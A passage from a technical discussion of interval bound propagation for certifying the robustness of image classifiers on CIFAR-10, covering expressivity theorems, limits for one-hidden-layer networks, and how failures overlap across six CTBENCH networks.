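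If there is any gap between the regions, the positive theorem applies again. A continuous function can be 1 on one region, −1 on the next and change gradually in the gap, and some network approximates it closely enough for IBP to certify both regions. Yang and colleagues found such gaps between the classes of CIFAR-10 training images, even with a box of radius 8/255 around each image, so there is a network that IBP can certify on all the training images.

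The other negative result allows gaps but covers only networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must be robust within α of each point and α is at most 1. IBP can't certify any such network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can classify those nine points robustly, but IBP can't prove that it does. CNN7 has several hidden layers, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

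Mirman and colleagues say that their results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, where certified accuracy has stalled at about 35%, the results only make such a gap plausible. The *CTBENCH* networks also suggest that the limit doesn't come from a fixed set of images that can't be certified. None of the six networks had more than 35.41% of the test images certified at this radius, but 47.9% of the images were certified for at least one network.

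The failures still overlap heavily, with all six networks failing on 5,206 of the 10,000 images, compared with about 766 if failures were independent. Some images may be harder, or the methods may share a weakness because they all use interval bounds. The tuning results also hint that these networks are already too restricted. Mao and colleagues found that a small penalty on large weights improved IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 but lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36% at 8/255.
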